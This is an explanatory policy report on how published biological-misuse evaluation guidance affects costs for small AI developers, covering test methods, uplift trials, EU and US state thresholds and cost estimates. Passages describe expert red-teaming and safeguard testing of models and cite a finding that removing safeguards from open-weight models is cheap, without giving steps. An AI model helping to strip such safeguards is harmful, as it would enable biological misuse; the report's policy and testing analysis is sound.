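# Does Published Evaluation Guidance Lower the Cost of Biological Risk Rules for Small AI Developers?

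## What is evaluation guidance for biological risk, and why would it change costs?

Evaluation guidance for biological risk is advice published by a regulator or standards body on how to test whether an AI model could help someone obtain, make or release a harmful biological agent. Specialists call this danger biological misuse risk. The guidance mostly concerns general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can discuss virology along with many other subjects. Some of the guidance is voluntary, and some is connected to a legal duty. Its effect on costs matters most to small developers, which build or adapt models with far less revenue and staff than Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

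Governments ask for such tests because they fear that a capable model could let an amateur or a hostile scientist do what once took a team of specialists. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of possible biological misuse of its models, involving, among other things, a highly pathogenic bird flu strain and the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The company banned the accounts but said that the users were working scientists and that it did not claim they meant harm. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, then called for global rules and described cyber and biological risks as "very serious topics", Axadle Times reported.

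There are also reasons for scepticism. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, points out in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step in a long process. An attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Experts who probed Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, tended to regard it as a force multiplier for research but not as capable of producing truly novel insights, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Stronger models have appeared since, which is one reason regulators want fresh tests for each generation.

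### How developers test for biological misuse

Question sets are the cheapest of the common methods because a computer can do most of the work. A typical set has hundreds or even thousands of questions, according to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency. A model that fails questions plainly easier than the harmful task would very likely fail the task too, so a low score can clear it. But NIST notes that the strongest models often match human experts on these easier questions, so the questions can no longer clear them. A question set might still clear a weaker model from a small developer.

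The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, convenes an international group of biological testers. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) cautions that better scores on knowledge tests may be weak evidence of extra risk when attackers are held back by a lack of materials, hands-on skill or laboratory capacity.

Task-based tests come closer to real use. The tester gives the model a job, which may be a short technical query or a process with many steps, and grades the result. In the most demanding versions, the model works as an agent, operating software tools by itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test of this kind, recommends that a program, rather than a person or another model, check the files the agent produces. It also recommends that testers specify exactly how well people do on the same tasks, because a score of 60 percent is hard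 to interpret without that comparison. Writing good tasks takes specialists, which raises the cost even when grading is automatic.

In expert red-teaming, virologists or biodefence specialists question the model at length, as a malicious user might, and judge whether its answers are accurate and would work in practice. NIST suggests that developers consider a separate team for each route to a weapon, which multiplies the demand for experts who are already scarce. The agency acknowledges that some developers have neither the expertise nor access to it. Testers also usually stop once harmful content appears, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), so they don't learn whether a user could have acted on it.

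Uplift fills this gap by measuring how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with the other resources available to them, such as a search engine. A human uplift study works much like a drug trial, with one group that gets the model and one that does not. Some studies test only mental work. In March 2026 researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave novices access to several leading models and compared their performance on biosecurity knowledge tasks with that of novices who had only internet search. Other studies test laboratory work, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents. NIST rates laboratory studies as the most comprehensive form and the most resource-intensive, and few exist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman, Mathiowetz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial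 of novices doing this kind of laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

To detect the same effect, a start-up needs as many volunteers for such a study as a large company does. Suppose that 20 percent of novices complete a task with internet search, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 30 percent with the model. With the usual settings (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² = 290 people, or 580 in total. A study designed to detect a rise to 50 percent needs only about 36 people per group, but it is more likely to miss smaller rises.

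Safeguard tests, by contrast, examine the refusals, filters and account checks around a model. Their cost varies more than that of any other method. In the cheapest tests, the tester sends harmful queries and counts how often the model declines, a method that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, classes as a benchmark. In the most expensive, skilled attackers try to break through the defences. A good result shows that the controls held in the tested set-up but, as NTI stresses, not that the model lacks the dangerous ability. This distinction matters for developers who publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone download and run it. Guerra's team at RAND found that stripping the safeguards from such models was trivial and cheap.

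All the tests of a model's ability depend on elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do so that the test does not underestimate it. Elicitation may involve better prompts, more computing time per answer, extra tools or further training. NTI gives the example of a score that can change when the tester sets the model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max", a setting that reports do not always mention. NTI accepts a poor score as evidence of inability only if the test could have detected the ability and the tester tried hard enough to bring it out. A firm that spends less on elicitation is therefore more likely to get a reassuring result but has less reason to rely on it.

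Even a well-run test does not measure biological risk directly. NTI explains that to infer risk from a score, someone has to specify who the attacker is, where the model will be used and how harm would follow, and then show that the model removes an obstacle on that path or makes the harm worse. These steps require judgement from people who are expensive to hire.

### Law, code, standard and guidance

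How much a firm must spend also depends on the legal force of the text that describes the test. A law binds every company within its scope, and the authorities can enforce it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general-purpose models, to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate the risks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the Act is vague on how to do this. From 2 August 2026 the Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order its recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

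A code of practice describes one accepted way of meeting the law, and signing it is voluntary. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises companies that sign and adhere to the Code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other means. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the EU AI Act. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, the Code also informs how the Commission judges the alternatives they propose.

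A technical standard is a specification that companies, experts and public bodies agree on within a standards organisation. Following it is voluntary, but some standards have legal consequences. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Under the AI Act, a company that complies with one gets a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities start from the assumption that it obeys the law on the points the standard covers. CSET uses the same phrase for the Code, but the Act attaches the presumption to the harmonised standard and lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists.

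A developer can ignore voluntary guidance without legal penalty, though a legislature, a court or a large customer may later treat it as the standard for reasonable care.

The most important texts for biological testing fall into different classes. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a code in the sense just described. Its chapter on severe risks, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to assess, among other things, whether a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

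The NIST guidelines are voluntary. Their second public draft, from January 2025, has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The guidelines mainly concern the companies that first develop a model, and they cover marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to the dangers that exist without it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which is a written policy on how they assess severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a risk level. Neither law requires a specific biological test.

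### Two hypotheses about cost

Published evaluation guidance could save firms money because, without a shared method, each firm has to choose which scenarios to consider, find or write the tests, decide what to compare the results with, and persuade a regulator that all this was enough. GovAI found that methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between providers, so even the regulator struggles to compare the results. A public method would spare each firm from inventing its own, and companies without a biosecurity team would gain the most. The Code refers to a similar idea as "collaborative efficiency" and gives the sharing of test methods and infrastructure as an example.

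The opposing hypothesis is that the public method itself is the problem. The largest laboratories have most of the experience of testing for biological misuse, so written guidance on good practice is likely to describe what they do. Their routine then becomes the least that any developer must do to comply. The wording of the Code gives this worry some support. Its glossary, in the copy at the Future of Life Institute, defines best practice as what developers of models with systemic risk accept as best, and the state of the art as something beyond that. Signatories commit to evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". Read literally, this requirement becomes stricter whenever the leading developers improve their tests. CSET, which welcomed the chapter, called it a minimum standard that went far beyond industry practice at the time.

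Defenders of guidance can answer that a baseline can vary by developer. The Code's recitals allow simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms where that is proportionate, and NIST accepts that practice may vary with a developer's size and resources. The savings depend on whether this flexibility applies to the tests themselves or only to the paperwork.

Much of the cost of assessing biological risk is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. For illustration, a €1 million assessment would take 0.01 percent of the yearly revenue of a company that earns €10 billion and 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns €10 million. A public method can most plausibly remove the cost of designing the assessment, since one regulator can do that once for everybody. Each firm would still have to run the tests on its own models.

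Published guidance can save a firm the cost of designing tests but raise the cost of running them. Let D be the cost of designing a method, R the cost of running the firm's own choice of tests on one model, R* the cost of running the published tests on one model, and n the number of models. Without guidance the firm pays D + nR. With guidance it pays roughly nR*, plus a little for adapting the method. Guidance therefore lowers the total only if D is greater than n(R* − R). If the firm would have run the published tests anyway, R* equals R and the firm saves D, less the cost of adapting the method. If the published tests add an expert panel or a volunteer trial for a firm that would otherwise have used only a question set, the extra running cost can exceed D with the first model.

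Much depends on what R would have been. A firm that no law covers might have tested nothing, in which case D and R are both zero and following the guidance can only add expense. A firm that the AI Act covers never had that option, so the fair comparison is with the cost of whatever the Commission would have accepted without a Code, which nobody knows exactly.

R* is also uncertain, because official advice does not always settle how cheap a test may be. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside testers. The network advises testers to balance statistical power against budget, but describes whether versions of a test that need less computing count as good practice as an "open research question".

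## Which developers do the rules reach?

Published guidance can change a developer's legal costs only if a law covers that developer. In the EU and three American states, the main test is training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The states also consider revenue when deciding who is covered, but the EU does not, so a company with almost no income can have European duties on biological testing.

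### The European thresholds

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep documentation and share information about the model. The duty to test applies only to models with systemic risk, a category limited to general-purpose models.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) added a numerical threshold. Under the guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* called this a fairly straightforward criterion that companies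 should find easy to apply.

The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is only an indication that a model is general-purpose, though. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's example of a model that transcribes speech. It produces text and its training compute exceeds the threshold, but it is not general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

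The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can include arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

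A challenge would probably depend on how the model compares with the most advanced models, because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed theirs. The Commission has broad leeway to decide what that means, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog from the law firm DLA Piper. A small developer's case should get stronger with time, since a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the leading models every year. But the developer needs test results and legal advice to make the case, so even a successful challenge costs money.

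The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter did not expect small firms to be in this position. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, they say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and that they repeatedly told the Commission's AI Office this. They write that the 10^25 threshold may have been appropriate when it captured a handful of models, but that estimates suggest hundreds will cross it within a few years.

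The warning is about the number of models, and one company can release several a year, so the number of providers should grow more slowly. But the new providers would probably be smaller than those already covered, and they would face a Code written with the makers of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in mind. The chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, or state that it would enforce the duties only for frontier-specific risks. They also wanted a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption. That last change could help small firms most, because a slow procedure can take longer than a model stays commercially useful.

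Size affects how a firm may comply with the Act, not whether the systemic-risk duties apply. Under the Commission's general definitions, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either at most €50 million in yearly turnover or at most €43 million in total assets. An SMC exceeds those limits but has fewer than 750 staff and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in assets. A 60-person laboratory with €1 billion in the bank can therefore be an SME if its turnover is at most €50 million and no larger company holds a big enough stake for its figures to be added to the laboratory's.

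Many small developers adapt someone else's model instead of training one from scratch. They often do this by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. The Guidelines call these developers downstream modifiers. A modifier becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if its changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a difference when the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original model. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, it should use one-third of 10^23 FLOP, or of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes becoming a provider in this way as exceptional.

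The duties of a modifier that does cross the line depend on the original model. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier has to document only its own changes and the data behind them. If the original had systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The one-third test does not apply to a company that keeps training its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that such work is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

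### The American state thresholds

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a broad model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The count includes compute the developer uses for later fine-tuning or other material modifications. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. These definitions appear in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

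The revenue test matters because only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk from biological weapons. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each model and reporting serious incidents.

New York originally defined large developers by compute, but the legislature replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The change favours companies that have spent heavily on training but have not yet earned much. Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

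These laws also apply to companies based in other states and countries. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* advises that they reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. The law firm counts only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As in Europe, a fixed compute threshold will capture more models over time, but the revenue test should exempt most of the additional small developers from the heavier duties.

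Revenue roughly indicates what a company can afford, which matters when a test costs the same for everyone, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that a threshold should follow from the outcome a policy is meant to achieve, and gives training compute and the number of users as example measures. On that principle, company size alone is a poor test for biological risk. It could miss a start-up with twenty employees whose model helps someone build a weapon, and cover a bank with billions in revenue that trains a harmless one. The state laws partly avoid this problem by applying the revenue test only after a model has crossed the compute threshold.

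Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to be able to replace a measure that stops working, as well as adjust its value. California's legislators seem to have expected that such changes might be needed. In SB 53's findings, they say they want to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accept that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend any changes. One aim is for "large frontier developer" to apply to well-resourced developers. A start-up with several billion dollars of investors' money is well-resourced in the ordinary sense, so the revenue test may not always exempt it.

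| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video (indicative) | Documentation and information duties, without biological testing |
| EU: model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption the developer can contest), or designation by the Commission | Evaluation and mitigation of severe risks, including biological misuse |
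| EU: downstream modifier | More than one-third of the original model's training compute; if unknown, one-third of 10^23 FLOP, or of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk (indicative) | A provider's duties, in full if the original model has systemic risk |
| EU: SME | Fewer than 250 staff, and turnover up to €50 million or assets up to €43 million | Possible simplified compliance |
| EU: SMC | Above the SME limits but fewer than 750 staff, and turnover up to €150 million or assets up to €129 million | Possible simplified compliance |
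| California, New York, Illinois: frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning | Basic transparency and incident reports |
| California, New York, Illinois: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

### A start-up, a fine-tuner and a university

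A hypothetical start-up has 60 employees, €1 billion from investors and €20 million in yearly sales. It trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access in Europe and America. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so the company must assess biological misuse unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. It has no duties in the three states because the model is below 10^26 FLOP.

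Suppose the start-up's next model takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The start-up would then be a frontier developer under the state laws but not a large one, so it still wouldn't need a safety framework there. That would change in the year after its revenue passed $500 million, or if a much bigger company bought it, because the revenue of affiliates under common control counts towards the total. For a company like this, guidance on biological testing affects legal costs mainly through European law.

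A company that fine-tunes an open model is in a much easier position. If the original model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to meet the European criterion. A fine-tuning run of 10^22 FLOP uses one four-thousandth of the original's compute. The Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models, and argued that small modifications should not bring undue burdens.

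California's and New York's rules also don't cover this company, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required compute. An earlier version of the Illinois bill is worded a little more loosely and might allow an argument that the original developer's compute counts too. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three states' definitions as materially identical, so the difference probably has no practical effect.

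Compute is a weak guide to the biological risk of a modification, however. RAND found that removing the safeguards from an open model is cheap. A company could do that with a tiny fraction of the original compute and release a version that is much easier to misuse. The Commission might still treat this company as a provider, because the legal test is whether systemic risk changes significantly, which is broader than the one-third criterion. The Commission assesses this case by case, so a small firm that relies only on the one-third criterion takes some legal risk.

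University groups are even less likely to reach the thresholds, because few have enough computing power. The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Hopkins (2025) points out in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that this exemption is narrow. It does not cover models for commercial use, so a group that plans to license its model to companies may not qualify.

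New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic AI research, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. The definitions in California's law include no such exemption. The version of the Illinois bill before the final one doesn't either, though its duties apply only to individuals and nongovernmental organisations, which may leave out state universities. A big private university can take in more than $500 million a year. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP in Illinois, it could count as a large frontier developer even if the research group behind the model had a small budget.

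### Specialised biological models

The company EvolutionaryScale makes ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. The user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through the company's online service, which filters requests for safety.

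Such models raise a different concern for biological policy from chatbots, which might allow more people to attempt an attack. Hopkins, a health security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that a biological model could in future make an attack far more devastating by helping to design a more dangerous pathogen.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, considered seven steps between the intention to attack and the release of a biological agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these are subjective ratings based on the model's documentation, and they have not checked them against experiments. They also cite researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to real-world risk.

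Their legal case is stronger than their risk estimate. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. Even the smallest ESM3 has enough parameters. Another recital lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. The annex that guides the Commission in designating models with systemic risk mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Legislators would probably not have included that example if they wanted to exclude every model that works with proteins or DNA.

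The Guidelines, however, expect a general-purpose model to generate language, on the grounds that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more widely than any other kind of output. Their examples of models outside the rules include systems for playing chess and modelling the weather or physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues conclude from this that ESM3 does not appear to be meaningfully regulated, although they think it should be. The Commission's power to designate smaller models does not solve the problem by itself, because it applies only to models that are already general-purpose.

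Hopkins sees two ways around this obstacle. First, the Guidelines do not specify that the language must be human, and proteins can be described as a language with amino acids for words. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a scholarly review, calls ESM3 a large language model that has learnt the "grammar" of proteins. Second, in exceptional cases, the Guidelines accept a model that does not meet the language criterion but still performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

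The argument from protein language looks weaker, because the Commission's stated reason for the criterion includes the ability to communicate, and people don't communicate in amino acid sequences. The argument from generality has more support in the Act itself, though someone would still have to decide whether many tasks within one science amount to a wide range. The Commission can give its view, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

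Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest ESM3, trained on 771 billion tokens (the small units into which a model's data is divided), but Hopkins attributes about the same compute to the largest version. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. By that rule, one pass through the data would take about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the 98-billion-parameter model and only 6.5 × 10^21 for the smallest, so Hopkins' figure is more plausible. On this estimate, the downloadable version would need more than 15 passes through the data to exceed 10^23 FLOP, so it might not meet the Commission's numerical criterion even if proteins counted as language.

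Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, which they consider the easiest short-term step, or revise the Guidelines without involving other institutions. Amending the Act would be more durable but slower. American state laws leave less doubt, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is at a hundredth of their threshold.

For now, a small company that builds protein models probably has no duty under these laws to test for biological misuse, whatever the testing guidance recommends. If the Commission widened the scope and designated the company's model, the company would face the full systemic-risk duties. It would also get less help from published methods than a chatbot developer would, because question-and-answer tests in English do not suit a model that produces protein sequences.

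### Firms outside the law

A firm that no law covers may still have to follow a published method if a customer or insurer requires it. A hospital might ask a software supplier for evidence of biological testing before signing a contract. An insurer could charge a higher premium to a developer that has not run the recommended tests, and a government department could require them in a tender. Such pressure is plausible, but this is a prediction based on incentives. Showing that it happens often would require evidence from actual contracts, insurance policies and tenders.

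The Code's text gives firmer support for the idea that small developers could face pressure from model suppliers. In its recitals, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and downstream modifiers on risk assessment, and accept that this may involve agreements to share information. A signatory could therefore include a request for information in its licence to a start-up that builds on its model. The recital sets no terms, so the supplier might ask for a short description of the product or for detailed test results.

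Courts could also extend the influence of guidance. The RAISE Act and the Illinois bill create no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue a developer simply for breaching them. But both preserve rights and remedies under other laws, so the person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim and cite published guidance as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Judges might not accept this argument, especially against a firm that the legislature chose not to regulate.

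New York's RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or company is responsible for a harm. If a victim sued a large laboratory over a model that a start-up had fine-tuned, the laboratory could blame the start-up's changes. The start-up would then have good reason to want records of its own tests, even though the Act did not require it to run any.

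## What does a biological risk assessment cost, and which parts can guidance remove?

A firm that assesses its model for biological misuse, whether for a regulator or a customer, pays for specialists, computing time and paperwork. Public figures for these costs are incomplete. The most detailed estimate for European developers is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo that The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, wrote while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The memo covers every kind of risk, so biology accounts for only part of its totals.

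The Future Society estimated compliance costs of about €824,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP: €362,500 for internal evaluations, €101,162 for external evaluations, and €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system (a company's written procedures for controlling its own work). The same method gives about €1.41 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The larger model needs 33 times the investment, but its compliance costs are only 1.7 times as high, so they fall from 1.34 percent of the investment to 0.07 percent.

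The Future Society called these costs negligible and used them to argue for stricter rules. But some of its assumptions fit a large company better than a small one. The €60.7 million investment in the smaller model includes €41.4 million for staff, which is half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022. A start-up with the same hardware and a wage bill of €8 million would invest about €27 million, and the same compliance work would cost 3 percent of that. The memo also excludes the red-teaming that it assumes every affected company already does, so a firm without a red team would have to build one first. The estimate is also based on a European Parliament draft that differs from the Act legislators adopted.

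### Designing the tests

A firm that designs its own assessment can spend a lot on writing the questions alone. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, cost $0.4 million, and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology research questions, cost $2.9 million. Once a set exists, another developer can use it for almost nothing.

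The EU is paying for some of this work. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the European Commission sought contractors to run workshops on how severe harms might come about, define scenarios and thresholds, and write a reference procedure and a reporting template. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) values the tender at €9 million, split into six lots, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. An equal split would give that lot €1.5 million, though the real share may differ. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot and will work on it for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

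Small developers will benefit only from what the Commission publishes, and according to the notice, the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission. It has good reasons to keep them private, since developers could train their models on public test questions and detailed biological scenarios could help an attacker. But a start-up might then get scenarios, thresholds and a template for free and still have to write or license the test questions.

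Public question sets also go out of date. METR notes that models seem to beat most biology benchmarks within months. A regulator that keeps replacing its tests saves developers the cost of designing new ones for each generation of models.

Practitioners see the same advantage in sharing. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some proposed that several organisations build shared libraries of tasks and split the cost, and expected "huge economies of scale". Paskov and colleagues caution that standard tasks can lead researchers to settle on what is easy to measure, which may not be what matters. Small developers would then save money on tests that no longer detected the danger.

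### Staff, computing time and outside testers

Guidance does much less to reduce the cost of running the tests, which recurs with every model. The Future Society's estimate for internal evaluations covers five extra people for three months. Three are legal and operations staff at €200,000 a year, and two are red-teamers or research scientists at about €425,000 a year, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job advertisement. These are San Francisco salaries, which The Future Society says are usually two to three times the European level. It also assumes that more capable models take longer to evaluate, with four months needed at 10^25 FLOP and more than five at 10^26.

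A published method can guide these specialists, but the firm still has to hire them. METR considers a shortage of talent, more than of money, the main obstacle to more laboratory trials. Governments are recruiting from the same small group. SecureBio (2026), a member of the FAR.AI consortium, announced that it would develop biological evaluations for the Commission. It had already won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If new guidance makes many firms look for biosecurity experts at once, fees may rise before more experts enter the field.

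Automated grading could reduce the hours that experts spend on each model. Persaud, Lee and colleagues at RAND tested an automated grader on instructions that a model had written for common laboratory procedures, in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025). They concluded that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study before anyone could judge how effective it was. A regulator could fill this gap by publishing a grader that it had checked against human experts, which would spare each firm most of that checking.

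The Future Society's cost estimate for internal evaluations is based entirely on salaries, with no separate amount for computing. Computing costs depend heavily on the kind of test. For example, asking 1,000 questions ten times each, at 5,000 tokens per attempt and $10 per million tokens, would cost $500. At the same price, an agent test with 100 tasks, 20 attempts at each and 2 million tokens per attempt would cost $40,000. Guidance cannot reduce computing costs much, and it increases them for a firm that would otherwise have done less elicitation than the published method requires.

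External evaluators are a clearer case of an added cost. The Future Society estimated their price at €101,162 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, €137,948 at 10^25 and €410,201 at 10^26. It based these figures on conversations with experts and prices in comparable regulated industries, because universities and non-profits were doing most of this work and there was no real market price. It expected a mature market to develop systematic procedures, much like those for product audits. A published method could speed this up by letting evaluators sell the same service to many clients. But a firm that would otherwise have done all its own testing still has to pay the whole fee, even if the fee has fallen.

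Government contracts give some idea of prices. In *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) offered £950,000, excluding VAT, for 12 months of work on chemical and biological evaluations at the AI Safety Institute, including calibrating automated graders and supporting human uplift studies. That contract was for a government testing programme, so one developer's assessment should cost less. For a narrower review of the institute's risk assessment methods, DSIT considered offers between £63,542.92 and £64,000. A company that wanted an outside opinion on its method, without any testing, might pay something similar.

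### Laboratory trials with volunteers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a laboratory trial, the most demanding method. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post for METR by one of its leaders, and took four people's dedicated work for more than a year. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. That leader wants more such trials and presents the price as modest because it falls between the costs of the two question sets. For a start-up with $20 million in yearly sales, it would be almost a tenth of revenue.

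Much of the expense comes from having people work in a real laboratory for a long time. The researchers scheduled 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or almost 24,000 participant-hours in total. They paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. All participants could use the internet, but only half could use AI tools, which were leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers also needed an equipped laboratory with separate areas for the two groups, ethics approval, safety training, and staff who could judge the results without knowing which group had produced them.

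Even this trial was too small to settle its main question. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core series of tasks, but only 6.6 percent and 5.2 percent did, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The sample-size formula from the earlier volunteer example gives about 318 people per group as the size needed to detect a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, four times as many as this trial had.

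Smaller studies are cheaper but answer fewer questions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which some participants used ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others used only the internet. The pilot was too small to give statistically significant results, but the researchers identified several points in people's use of the model where controls might limit malicious use. A small firm could use such a pilot to improve its safeguards, but could not rely on it to show that its model adds no risk.

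A published protocol would remove some of the work of planning a trial, such as choosing tasks, defining the control group and deciding how to analyse the results. METR's author expects later trials to go faster for this reason. But the developer would still have to recruit people for each new model. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that an uplift study is "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun". Timing is also a problem for a firm that depends on a single product, because companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to METR. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

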